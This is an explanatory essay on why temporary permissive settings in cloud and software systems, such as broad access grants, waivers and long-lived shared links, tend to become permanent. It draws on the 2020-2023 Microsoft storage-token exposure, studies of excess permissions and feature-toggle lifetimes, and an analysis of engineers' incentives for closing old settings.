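# Why temporary permissive settings become permanent in deployed software systems

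## What a temporary permissive setting is, with one followed from start to finish

Software systems have rules, called controls, about who may read which files, which machines may connect to one another, and what checks a change must pass before it goes live. Engineers often loosen these controls, usually for good reasons. Moving data from an old system to a new one requires access rights that nobody needs afterwards, and a test may need a connection that the finished product will never use. A temporary permissive setting is a control that someone loosens for a purpose they expect to end, whether or not anyone tightens it again afterwards.

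Five forms are common:

- a broad permission, as when an engineer gives a migration script full rights over every database because working out the exact rights would take a day;
- an exemption from a check, as when a team excuses a storage account from a rule on data location because the account is due for deletion at the end of the quarter;
- an open network path, as when a tester lets the whole internet reach a trial server so that one contractor can log in from home;
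- a control left in report-only mode, where it records violations without blocking them, as when a security team runs a new rule as a warning for its first month;
- a credential with a distant expiry date, as when someone shares a folder for a summer project through a link that will work for thirty years.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, recommend some of these settings as a first step. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that they "might start with broad permissions" while they find out what a program needs, and can cut them back later. AWS's *How do I grant least-privilege permissions in IAM?* describes the company's ready-made permission sets as "a temporary baseline". On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can set a maximum lifetime for links to stored files, and Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*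 recommends beginning in a mode that only logs the links that exceed it. This is reasonable advice, because an engineer who guesses at exact permissions will often be wrong, and a rule that blocks from its first day may break things people rely on. But somebody then has to remember to tighten the setting. AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access* asks companies to withdraw a user's access to live systems once the user has finished the task that required it.

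### How cloud permissions work

Four words cover most of the machinery. An identity is the person or program making a request. A credential is what the identity presents to prove itself, such as a password or a long secret key. A role is a named bundle of permissions, for example permission to read and restart a group of servers. A policy is a written rule stating who may do what to which resource. (Usage varies a little between companies. At AWS a role is itself an identity, one that a person or program takes on for a while.)

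AWS's *How IAM works* describes how IAM, AWS's access-control service, decides whether to allow an action. A person or program first signs in with a credential, which IAM matches to an identity. Each action after that is a separate request that includes the action, the resource, the identity and details such as the network address and the time. IAM then gathers the policies that apply. It refuses the action if no policy allows it or if any policy explicitly forbids it, and otherwise normally allows it.

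Azure works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, an administrator grants access by assigning an identity a role over a scope (the set of resources the grant covers), and withdraws access by removing that assignment. Grants are cumulative, so someone who can change everything in an account and then receives a read-only role on one part of it can still change everything. If an engineer gives a program broad rights for a migration, granting the correct narrow rights afterwards does not reduce its access, and somebody still has to delete the original grant.

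*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles, two of which bear directly on temporary settings. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage an accident or error can do, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects that a privilege has caused harm. Read strictly, the rule also limits how long privileges last, because a finished job requires none.

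The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should start from no access and list the conditions that permit it. (A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one.) Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal. Similarly, people soon notice a permission that is too narrow because it stops their work, but a leftover permission that is too broad stops nothing, so normal use doesn't reveal that it is still there. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and staff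 may use only in an emergency. Propping that door open for an afternoon's deliveries would be a temporary permissive setting.

The 1975 tutorial also treated changing permissions over time as harder than specifying them once. Suppose an owner discovers that a file contains something sensitive while another user has it open. Letting that user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately may badly disrupt their work. Anyone who wants to close an old permissive setting today faces a similar choice, usually without knowing who is still using it.

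### Three things that look alike

A scan can show that a database is open to the internet, but not why. Someone may have opened it for a test and never closed it. Someone may have opened it by mistake, by ticking the wrong box. Or the company may have considered the danger and decided to accept the risk indefinitely, perhaps because customers connect to the database directly. Only the first case is a temporary permissive setting that stayed in place.

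The three cases differ in what people intended, so they need different remedies. A setting that outlived its purpose needs an end and someone responsible for ending it. Better reminders would not prevent a mistake, because nobody knew there was anything to be reminded of, but a safer form or a tool that catches the error would help. For a deliberate risk, the decision itself needs to be examined. Counting all three together inflates the number of forgotten settings and makes any single remedy look less effective than it is.

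Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the setting, such as a ticket, a comment in the code, or an end date that someone later changed. Companies often fail to keep such evidence, and their tools do not always require it. Azure Policy, a service that checks whether a customer's resources follow the customer's own rules, lets an administrator record an exemption as a "waiver", which Microsoft defines as temporary acceptance of a resource that breaks the rule. The end date is optional. Microsoft's documentation of the feature has an example of each kind: a storage team gets a waiver until the end of 2020 for a resource it plans to delete, and a storage account needs public network access "for business purposes", with no end in view. Microsoft's *Exempt resources from recommendations*, written for a related security product, labels the category "Risk accepted (waiver)", again with an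 optional date. An auditor who finds a waiver with no date therefore cannot tell from the record whether the team accepted the risk permanently or meant to revisit it. Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire* advises customers to set a date because waivers are meant to be temporary.

Settings can also change class. An old test connection becomes a deliberate risk if a manager reviews it and decides, with reasons, to keep it. Until then, it is still a temporary setting that stayed, even if it has been there for years and looks permanent. One setting can also belong to two classes at once, like the one in the next case, which was too permissive by mistake and stayed too long through neglect.

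### The Microsoft storage link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, the paper *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* directed readers to a public Microsoft repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the image-recognition models it studied. The model files were in a private Azure storage account, so someone at Microsoft put a special link in the repository to let the public download them. Three years later, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the link gave access to far more than the models. Wiz published its account, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, in September 2023, and Microsoft (2023) published a shorter report the same month. The two accounts agree on the events of June 2023, but the earlier dates and the figure of 38 terabytes come only from Wiz.

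The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a credential that is built into a web address and works for anyone who has the address. The person who creates the token chooses what it covers (a single file, a container of files or the whole account), what the holder may do, and when it expires. The creator's browser then signs these choices with the storage account's master key. Because the signing happens on the creator's machine, Azure keeps no record of the token, and the storage account still looks private to anyone who inspects it.

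The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. Its creator was best placed to limit it and could have restricted it to reading the model files. The token that Wiz later examined gave full control of the entire account, including permission to delete and overwrite files. Neither company named the creator or explained the choice of permissions, though Microsoft wrote that a researcher had included the token "inadvertently". Administrators had no way to list the token, so they could not cancel it. They could have prevented it by disabling such tokens on the account beforehand, or perhaps spotted it afterwards by switching on access logs, but both had to be done separately for each account, and logging cost more for busier accounts.

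The link was due to expire automatically on 5 October 2021. The next day, according to Wiz's timeline, someone changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Azure set no upper limit on the date, so a thirty-year extension took no more effort than a short one. The one-day gap suggests that downloads stopped working and somebody fixed them, but this is an inference, as neither company gave a reason. Because the expiry date is part of what the key signs, changing it meant generating a new token and pasting a new address into the repository. Whoever did this could also have narrowed the token's scope and permissions.

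The renewal also makes the case hard to classify. The excessive scope was a mistake, and both companies treat it as one, but it is less clear whether the duration was. A page offering research models for download has no obvious end date, and the person who chose 2051 may have wanted the download to last indefinitely. In that case, the public link to the models would be deliberately permanent. But there is no sign that anyone decided to keep the whole account open for thirty years. That wider access had an end date, and when the date arrived, the renewal that repaired the download also extended the wider access. In this respect it behaved like a temporary permissive setting that stayed in place, even if it began as an error.

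Microsoft's security staff also had a chance to close the link. The company regularly rescans the full history of its public repositories for leaked credentials, and a scan detected the link at some point before Wiz's report, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft said it had since fixed the cause, but did not say whether a person or a program had made the judgement, or when. GitHub runs a separate scan on new public code, which at the time looked for Azure links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. After the incident, Microsoft extended that scan to cover links with overly broad permissions or expiry dates too far in the future.

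By June 2023 the account held 38 terabytes of private material, including workstation backups of two employees who had left the company by the time Microsoft wrote its report. In the backups, Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 Microsoft employees. Write access was arguably more dangerous than read access, because the published models used a file format that can run code when loaded. An intruder could have planted malicious code in the models and reached everyone who trusted the repository. Neither company reported that anyone had done this, and Microsoft's investigation found no exposure of customer data.

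Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. Administrators can attach a central rule to some kinds of link and later withdraw it, but Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* notes that account-level tokens, the kind used here, do not support such rules. The remaining way to revoke one is to replace the master key, which also invalidates every other token signed with it. Microsoft's *Use stored access policies to delegate access to Azure Storage* adds that the owner must then update every application that used the old key. An administrator who only suspected that an old link gave too much access would have had reason to hesitate. A working link was back on GitHub by 7 July, thirteen days after the revocation. The old link had been live for almost three years, the last twenty months of them beyond its original expiry date, and it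 had twenty-eight years left when it was revoked.

The companies disagreed about the cause. Microsoft said that the SAS feature had no vulnerability and that users must handle tokens as carefully as any other secret. It recommended a lifetime of one hour or less. Wiz blamed the use of account-level tokens for sharing, because nobody can track them. The feature worked as designed, but the events of October 2021 favour Wiz's explanation. The original expiry date took effect, and the design then let one person replace it with a date thirty years away without anyone else seeing the change. A one-hour limit also doesn't suit a public download that readers may want months later. Wiz suggested keeping material meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, which suits such a download better because even a link that never expired would have opened only public files.

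Microsoft now advises customers to disallow authorization by master key and to use a newer kind of link that is tied to a user's identity and lasts at most seven days. The older kind remains available. Administrators can set a maximum lifetime for it, and Microsoft strongly recommends blocking links that exceed the maximum, but the default is only to log them. If an administrator sets a limit of one day and changes nothing else, the account will still accept a link valid until 2051.

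## Measuring how many temporary settings have outlived their purpose

A company that wants to clear out its leftover temporary settings first needs a rough count of them, but no system records one. Most published measurements count something easier, such as unused permissions or keys above a certain age. Either figure can differ greatly from the number of temporary settings that have outlived their purpose.

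### How to make the count

The count begins with a list of every grant, exemption and other setting that loosens a control. Cloud services can produce most of this list on request, but an inventory of the account behind the Microsoft storage link would have missed the token that exposed the account. Whoever makes the list should also search code and documents for credentials, and note which kinds of setting the list cannot cover.

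The next step is to compare what each identity is allowed to do with what it does. An investigator can search the access logs for permissions that have gone unused for, say, 90 days, although this misses a job that runs once a year. Another method is to work out from a program's code which permissions it needs, but this misses calls made through third-party components. Both methods are accurate enough for a count, though not necessarily for deciding which permissions to delete.

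Each item then needs an age, an owner and a reason. Age should run from the day someone first loosened the control, not from the latest edit. The public had already had access through the Microsoft link for fifteen months when someone renewed it in October 2021. A register that restarts the clock at every renewal would count that link as new and so undercount old exceptions.

A setting's owner matters because often nobody else knows whether its purpose has ended. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) cites an analysis of 100 GitHub repositories in which temporary switches in code tended to be removed sooner if they had a named owner. Careful teams may both name owners and clean up old switches, so naming an owner may have less effect than this suggests.

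Telling a leftover setting from a mistake or a deliberate risk requires knowing why someone chose it. Where no reason survives, it is most accurate to record the reason as "unknown" and give the result as a range. The lower end counts only old settings with evidence of a temporary purpose that has ended, and the upper end adds the unknowns.

### Permissions that programs do not need

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions granted to 789 serverless AWS applications with the permissions those applications required. In a serverless application, the developer supplies short programs, called functions, and AWS runs them on its own machines when something triggers them. Developers often write the functions' permissions in a file beside the code, so the researchers could make the comparison without access to anyone's cloud account.

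The researchers searched GitHub in October 2025 for projects labelled "serverless" and kept those with at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. They narrowed these to AWS applications that used one common development tool, were written in one of the main programming languages and included a permissions policy. Their program, PrivLess, traced each call from a function's code to an AWS service and looked up the permission that call requires in a table they had compiled from AWS's documentation and software. It then compared the required permissions with those the developer had granted. To limit false alarms, PrivLess also accepted some permissions without a visible call if the function used the same service in a similar way.

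PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages were much further apart, at 683 granted and 2.4 needed (the paper's introduction gives 419 and 1.55), almost entirely because of 184 applications whose developers had used a wildcard. A wildcard is a symbol that grants every action in a service, or every action whose name begins a certain way. The paper's averages imply that those 184 applications held about 98% of all the permissions in the sample. The headline finding that 99.65% of permissions could be removed therefore mostly reflects the use of wildcards.

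Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report that 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions for privilege escalation, which an intruder could use to gain further permissions, for example by taking on a more powerful role. But the body of the paper equates 18.8% with 93 applications, which is 11.8% of 789, and adds that 19 applications needed such permissions. That leaves at least 74 applications, or about 9%, that had them without needing them, so the share may be closer to one in ten unless the 18.8% refers to a smaller group.

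The researchers also tested whether applications still worked with the reduced permissions. They chose five applications, one of which failed to deploy, and ran the functions of the other four before and after the reduction. Behaviour stayed the same in 29 of 31 functions on a local imitation of AWS and in 21 of 31 on AWS itself, where deployment problems blocked many of the tests. The 29 and 21 include functions that failed both before and after. The researchers attributed only one failure to the reduction, which had removed a permission the application used through a third-party component. These results support the method, but the sample was small.

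The same five applications show that an unused permission was not necessarily meant to be temporary. A photo-management application gave all 18 of its functions seven face-recognition permissions that none of them used. The developer may have planned a feature but never built it, or built it and later removed it. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of 570 grants came from a wildcard for a deployment service that the functions never call. A third application, a starter template for new projects, gave five functions the same six database permissions, although each function needed only one. In at least the last two, the developers seem to have written one broad policy for everything because it was convenient, and nothing suggests that anyone expected to narrow it later.

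PrivLess does not measure age, so its figures cannot show how many of the excess permissions once had a purpose. Some of the projects may also be demonstrations that never held real data. In a working company, a search for unused permissions will flag some that are still needed, such as those of an emergency administrator account that may go unused for years. It will also miss a permission granted for a migration if the permission is now used every day because someone has since built a report that depends on it.

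### What security companies count

Security companies have larger samples, drawn from live systems, but they sell products that address the problem they measure. Tenable (2026), which sells software for finding and ranking security weaknesses, analysed data from cloud and company systems between April and October 2025. It reported that 65% of organisations had "unused or unrotated" cloud credentials, a category that combines unused keys with keys that people use every day but have not replaced. The figure counts organisations rather than keys, so if one such key is enough to qualify, a large company would probably be included. Tenable also reported that 49% of the identities with the most serious excess permissions were dormant. This figure is more informative because it covers identities with both too much access and no recent activity, but it does not show why anyone granted the access.

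Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and investigates breaches, states in its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) that 99% of more than 680,000 cloud identities had excessive permissions, some of them unused for 60 days or more. The report does not date the figure or explain how the company chose the identities, so it is unsafe to treat the figure as a measurement of 2026. A test that 99% of identities fail is also of little use for comparing companies, because a company that cleans up diligently will fail it almost as often as one that never does.

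Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) is the best recent source on the age of credentials. Its data, mostly from September 2026, cover thousands of Datadog's own customers, who pay for monitoring and security software and may not resemble other companies. Among AWS user accounts with at least one active access key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Where an AWS user had several keys, Datadog counted only the oldest. On Google Cloud, the equivalent share rose from about 17% to 29%. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

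The rise on AWS may reflect growing neglect, or it may reflect a fall in the number of new keys. Many companies are moving staff from permanent keys to a central sign-in that issues short-lived credentials. As they create fewer permanent keys, old ones make up a larger share of those that remain, even if the number of old keys hasn't grown. Datadog published percentages but not counts, so its figures cannot separate the two explanations. A key's age also doesn't show whether it is still needed, since a four-year-old key may belong to a backup job that runs every night.

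### How long temporary switches stay in code

None of these measurements tracks individual permissions from grant to removal. Software researchers have done this for feature toggles, which are switches in a program's code that turn a feature on or off without a new release. A developer might use one to hide an unfinished feature or show it to a few users first. Most toggles have no direct effect on security, so they are only a stand-in for permissive settings. They are useful to study because developers usually expect to remove them, and a project's version history shows when each one was added and removed.

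In *Feature toggles*, an early study, Rahman, Querel and colleagues (2016) examined 35 releases of Google's Chrome browser. Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021), summarizing the study in *On the Removal of Feature Toggles*, report that half of the toggles survived more than 12 releases, and that 53% of those meant to be short-lived were still in the code after more than 10. The number of toggles rose steadily except for one temporary drop, when the developers ran a campaign to remove old ones.

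Hoyos and colleagues then studied 12 open-source Python projects and found that 75% of toggle components (the places where the code checks a toggle) disappeared within 49 weeks. Some projects removed nearly all of their components, while others kept more than half beyond that point.

The researchers also examined 103 toggles that had stayed in the code for more than 49 weeks. Two of the researchers independently read the code, commit messages and discussions to judge how long the developers had meant each toggle to last. They judged 64% to be long-term by design and 19% short-term, and found no clear evidence for the other 17%. So somewhere between 19% and 36% of these old toggles had outlasted their intended use. A scan for age alone would have ranked a 360-week-old toggle as a worse problem than a 117-week-old one, even though the older toggle put a website into maintenance mode, which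 the site would always need, and the newer one was a fallback for an experiment.

The newest study, *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026), traced the histories of two much larger projects up to August 2025: Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. Both projects expect developers to remove toggles once a feature is stable. GitLab's developers added 3,442 toggles in about five years and removed 3,038, or 88%. Kubernetes developers added 603 in eight and a half years and removed 448, or 74%. The Kubernetes percentage is probably too high, because developers reformatted or reordered the list of toggles three times, so about 211 existing toggles were counted as both removed and added. Without those, the share removed is nearer 60%.

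Tërnava estimated toggle lifetimes with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that counts a toggle still present as having lasted at least until now. The median lifetime was 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. Kubernetes also publishes releases less often, and Tërnava calculated that both medians equal about six release cycles. With only two projects, this match may be a coincidence, but the difference in days does suggest that no single age limit suits every team, since a year-old toggle has outlasted most toggles in GitLab, while most in Kubernetes last longer than a year.

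Eight toggles in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had lasted longer than any toggle removed from the same project. Tërnava describes them as permanent in practice, which goes further than the data supports. One of the eight in Kubernetes, an experimental option for shrinking a service to zero running copies, was 2,353 days old, while the oldest toggle removed from that project had lasted 2,305 days. The 48-day difference is weak evidence that nobody will ever remove the option.

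### Why most exceptions end on time but most of those in force are old

A company can close the great majority of its exceptions on time and still have a backlog made up almost entirely of old ones, so these removal rates don't contradict the complaint that temporary things never go away.

Suppose a company grants 40 exceptions a week. Nine in ten end after two weeks, as planned, and one in ten lasts three years, or 156 weeks. After the first three years, the number in force settles at the number granted each week multiplied by the average number of weeks they last:

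40 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 156) = 40 × 17.4 = 696

| Kind of exception | Granted per week | Weeks each lasts | In force at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends as planned | 36 | 2 | 72 |
| Stays three years | 4 | 156 | 624 |
| All | 40 | 17.4 on average | 696 |

The long-lived exceptions are 10% of those granted but about 90% of those in force. The process looks broken to an auditor who lists the exceptions in force today, even though a manager who reviews last year's approvals will see that it works nine times out of ten. Both figures are accurate, but neither can replace the other. An exception's chance of appearing in a snapshot is proportional to how long it lasts, so a snapshot cannot show what usually happens to a new exception.

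The multiplication itself is a standard result in the mathematics of queues, where it goes by the name of Little's law. GitLab's toggles provide a rough check. Developers added about 55.5 a month, and the toggles they removed had lasted 166 days on average, or 5.4 months. Multiplying the two predicts about 302 toggles in the code at a time, but the actual average was 394. At that rate of addition, the average lifetime would have to be about 216 days to account for the actual number. The likeliest reason for the gap is that an average over removed toggles leaves out the ones that nobody has removed, which include some of the oldest. (The check is only approximate, partly because GitLab added 222 toggles in one batch in late 2020.)

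The same error can be far larger in a new register of exceptions. If the company in the example started its register a year ago, it has closed only two-week exceptions, because none of the long-lived ones has ended yet. Its closed exceptions would average two weeks, but the true average is more than seventeen weeks.

A young register also produces a misleading trend. It would show 280 exceptions in force after one year, 488 after two and 696 after three, even if people's behavior didn't change. Anyone who sees such a rise should check how long the company has kept the register before concluding that discipline is slipping.

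Some changes would reduce the backlog much more than others. If the punctual exceptions lasted one week instead of two, the backlog would shrink by only 36. If the share that stays three years fell from 10% to 5%, the backlog would eventually drop to 388. Limiting every exception to 26 weeks would bring it down to 176. Deleting all 624 long-lived exceptions at once would shrink the backlog fastest, but four new long-lived ones would still arrive each week, and the backlog would return to its original size after three years. Chrome's removal campaign may have had the same problem, since the number of toggles fell only temporarily.

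A company can avoid most of these problems by grouping exceptions by when it granted them and tracking each group. In the example, it grants 160 in four weeks, and 16 of those are still in force three months later. That number does not depend on the age of the register, and it reflects changes sooner than the total backlog does. If the share still in force fell to 5%, the next group would have 8 left after three months, while the backlog would take three years to settle at its new level. Someone would still have to read the reasons for those 8, because a few may be deliberate.

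## Finding out why an engineer left a setting open

An inventory shows how old a permissive setting is and perhaps who owns it, but the right remedy depends on why that person chose the setting and never closed it. The causes tend to arise in the same order. An engineer gets an error, finds that a broad grant clears it fastest, and moves on to other work. Other programs then start to rely on the grant, people forget what it was for, and closing it becomes risky for whoever tries. One person making reasonable choices can create many such settings, even without the company-wide loss of attention that theories of organisational drift address.

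### Too little access brings complaints and too much does not

Saltzer and Schroeder's contrast between visible refusals and unnoticed excess also applies to the work of system administrators, who run an organisation's servers. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that users tell administrators about refusals but rarely notice or mention excess access. Shen's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (2022), adds that an excessive grant can go unnoticed for months, until a breach reveals it.

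Engineers who grant too little access hear about it the same day, but those who grant too much may never hear about it, and this affects what they learn from experience. Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, surveyed 221 current and former operators (administrators). Given a list of common security mistakes, 196 admitted to at least one, but only 68 said that a mistake of their own had led to a security incident. The list also included mistakes unrelated to excessive permissions, such as missed updates and weak passwords, and some incidents probably escaped notice, but most operators who admitted a mistake reported no resulting incident.

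### A broad grant is the quickest repair

An engineer who writes a narrow AWS policy has to name each permission the program needs. *IAM Policy Autopilot*, by Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues at AWS (2026), reports more than 20,000 possible actions across more than 400 services. The program's code doesn't show every permission it needs. For example, a program that uploads a file to encrypted storage also needs permission to generate an encryption key. The storage service requests the key on the program's behalf, so the request doesn't appear in the program's code, and the engineer may learn of the requirement only when the upload fails.

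Each failed attempt tends to reveal only one missing permission. AWS Fundamentals' *Your IAM Wildcards Are a Tooling Problem*, a blog post about an online discussion among AWS users, quotes an engineer who refused to make 30 attempts at ten minutes each. That would take five hours, whereas granting every permission takes one attempt. Filieri and colleagues write that developers avoid the work by attaching an overly broad policy and "deferring refinement indefinitely". They did not measure how often developers intend to narrow the policy later, but the explanation fits the PrivLess results, in which wildcards accounted for nearly all the excess permissions.

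Having a central team write permissions can make them broader. One commenter in the same discussion reported that new policies had come to require so much paperwork that the central team combined ten narrow ones into one. Another said that staff who write permissions for other teams use wildcards to avoid the embarrassment of delivering a role that doesn't work. These are anecdotes, but both describe sensible responses to the incentives people face.

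Administrators who fix access-denied errors on an existing system behave similarly. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied how administrators responded when legitimate users could not get in. They defined a correct fix as one that lets in the people who should have access and keeps everyone else out. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, a 2026 study of similar material by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, reports that the data covered 486 real cases. According to Shen, the cases came from administrators' online forums and mailing lists, and the main result was that administrators resolved 38.1% of the access problems by granting too much access, which introduced a security misconfiguration.

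Xu and colleagues traced many of these misconfigurations to trial and error. An administrator who doesn't know why the system refused a request changes something, tries again, and stops when the request succeeds. Opening a whole folder to everyone lets the request through just as the correct fix would, and the administrator is likely to get there sooner. Earlier changes may also stay in place unless the administrator remembers to undo them. Xu and colleagues also studied access-denied messages and argued that poor feedback is a fundamental cause of the guessing.

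The 38.1% probably overstates the rate for everyday repairs, because people solve easy problems themselves and take the hardest ones to forums. Shen and colleagues also found bad advice on forums, including a question about a web server where the top-voted answer was to switch off its access control completely. The figure is also old, and newer studies did not repeat the measurement, though they suggest that the difficulty persists. Busch and colleagues analysed 316 forum posts from 2017 to 2023 about securing systems and found access control among the hardest subjects. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) covers about 251,900 posts on cloud security and privacy, and the Internet Society's summary of it lists authentication and access control as the most common challenge.

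Many of the cases in the 38.1% were simply mistakes rather than temporary settings, because an administrator who believes a repair is correct has no plan to reverse it. They still matter here because these administrators didn't know which permission the task required, and an engineer who wants to narrow a grant later needs the same information.

### Whether better information changes what people do

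If engineers grant too much access because they can't see which permission is missing, telling them should help. *Multiview* tested this in two experiments.

*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) examined log messages in five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where it could refuse access wrote nothing to the log at normal settings. Many of the existing messages omitted who made the request, what they tried to do, or which file or table they tried to reach. The researchers then built SecLog, a tool that searches a program's source code for access checks and identifies the details that a useful message should include.

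The researchers recruited 32 working professionals and gave each six real access problems, three on a file server and three on a database, with 30 minutes for each problem. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the original log messages and half saw improved ones. The researchers recorded every change and counted a repair as insecure if it granted more access than the request needed. According to Shen's thesis, participants made 27 insecure repairs in 96 attempts with the original messages and one in 96 with the improved ones. Repairs also took 64.2% less time on average with the improved messages.

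In one database problem, the user needed a single uncommon privilege, which lets a new table refer to an existing one, but the original message did not name it. Some participants guessed at more familiar privileges and, when those failed, granted everything. Eight of the 16 participants who saw the original message gave the user all privileges on the table, including permission to delete its contents, while nobody who saw the improved message did so.

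For the other experiment, Shen and colleagues built Multiview, a tool that suggests repairs. It repeats a refused request in a copy of the system, switching checks off and on to find the rule responsible. It then finds several ways to relax that rule, keeps those that grant the least access, and reports who else each one would let in. The 20 participants (11 professionals and nine graduate students) worked on five problems, with Multiview's report for two or three of them and without it for the rest. A security expert judged the repairs and found 22 of 50 attempts insecure without the report (44%), compared with one of 50 with it (2%). The report also cut the average time by 62%.

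In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a graduate school. Seven of the ten participants without a report made a security mistake. Four of them added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members could also read financial records. Only one participant with the report made an insecure repair. That participant also added the volunteer to the group, and had ignored the part of the report that listed the consequences of doing so.

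Another problem suggests that an accurate message may not be enough. The log showed that a search permission was missing somewhere on the path to a file, but not which folder lacked it. Three of the ten participants without a report searched for the message online and copied a command from a forum that gave every user of the machine access to every folder on the path.

Both experiments are small, and the people who built the tools also ran the tests, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The experiments are good evidence that people grant too much largely because they don't know what to grant, and that many will choose a narrower repair when they can see one. But the tools also made the narrow repair quicker, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of knowing more from that of saving time. An engineer who knows the right permission but needs a day's paperwork to get it may still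 ask for the broad one.

The experiments also ended once each participant finished the repair. They therefore measure how excess access begins, but not whether better information would persuade anyone to remove it a year later.

Some cloud companies now offer help of this kind. Google Cloud links error messages in its console to a page about the identity, permission and resource involved. Filieri and colleagues' tool, which AWS has released as open source, reads a program's code and writes a policy for it. Its policies were enough to run nine of ten test applications, and they permitted roughly a tenth as much as the best selection of AWS's ready-made policies. An engineer with a deadline may respond to a single failure, like that of the tenth application, by allowing everything.

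### Why the setting is harder to close a year later

The day after a migration, the engineer who granted temporary access for it knows what the access was for, and nothing else uses it. Closing it takes a minute and will probably break nothing, but it brings no visible benefit. The engineer therefore tends to put it off in favor of work that somebody is waiting for, since waiting a week seems harmless.

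Suppose the migration used a role that could read every customer database. Two months later, an analyst needs a weekly sales report and finds that this role already works. A few months after that, a colleague uses it for a backup check. Neither has to request access, so no ticket records the new uses. The engineer then moves to another team, and a successor inherits a role called "migration" that programs use every day. The migration is over, but removing the role would break the report and the backup check, which the successor has never heard of. Each needs only a small part of the access the role grants.

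A permission that seems unused can still be necessary. An engineer quoted by AWS Fundamentals described code that saves a crash report only when an outside service fails in an unusual way. Months of access logs might not show the code using its permission. If somebody removed that permission, they would discover the mistake during an emergency, when the crash report failed to save.

Dietrich and colleagues found that operators recognised parts of this sequence. About 77% of those surveyed had come across security misconfigurations that they attributed partly to one person having sole responsibility for a system. Interviewees gave the example of systems that miss updates because the person responsible has left. Several operators wrote that their organisations had planned security changes but never made them, or had made them and later reversed them. The survey recorded what operators believed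 rather than what an investigation found, and it did not establish why people reversed the changes. One plausible reason is that the tighter setting broke something.

Someone investigating an old setting can look for signs of each cause. A run of refused requests just before the grant suggests trial and error. A long gap followed by requests from unfamiliar programs suggests that others now depend on the setting. If the only person who ever edited it has changed jobs, talking to that person may be more useful than another month of logs.

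### What the engineer risks by closing it

The successor now has to decide whether to remove the permission, and the company and the successor stand to lose different amounts. In this invented example, removing the permission carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost the company £50,000, while leaving it in place carries a 0.1% chance each year of a breach that would cost the company £5 million. If the successor caused an outage, they would get a bad performance review and lose a bonus, a combined loss worth £5,000. If there were a breach, they would lose their job, a loss worth £50,000.

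| Event | Chance | Cost to company | Expected cost to company | Cost to engineer | Expected cost to engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage after removal | 2%, once | £50,000 | £1,000 | £5,000 | £100 |
| Breach if the permission stays | 0.1% a year | £5 million | £5,000 a year | £50,000 | £50 a year |

The company should remove the permission. Doing so has an expected cost of £1,000 but avoids an expected cost of £5,000 in the first year alone, so the company recovers the £1,000 in about ten weeks. The engineer needs two years to recover the £100. An engineer who expects to change jobs before then does better by leaving the permission in place, even though the table assumes that a breach would get them dismissed.

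This result holds even when engineers are careful and managers are fair. A breach can cost the company a hundred times as much as an outage, but an employee cannot lose much more than a job. Timing further reduces the engineer's incentive to remove the setting. An outage begins minutes after the engineer removes it, with the engineer's name on the change, while a breach may come years later, when it is hard to say whose inaction mattered. Companies do sometimes blame an individual for a breach. Dietrich and colleagues recount that Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, attributed its huge data breach to one employee who had failed to install an update. But even an engineer who expects to be blamed in this way faces an outage risk twenty times as high as the yearly breach risk.

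Reducing the engineer's penalty for an outage would help more than doubling the penalty for a breach. If the company stopped punishing honest mistakes and the outage cost the engineer only £1,000, the expected cost of removal would fall to £20, and the engineer would recover it in about five months. Doubling the penalty for a breach would only shorten the original two years to one, and few employers can impose a £100,000 penalty on anyone. This supports the use of blameless postmortems, which look for the causes of a failure without assigning guilt. In Dietrich and colleagues' survey, 77.4% of operators agreed that such reviews help to uncover important problems, but only 26 of the 221 agreed that their company budgets for mistakes.

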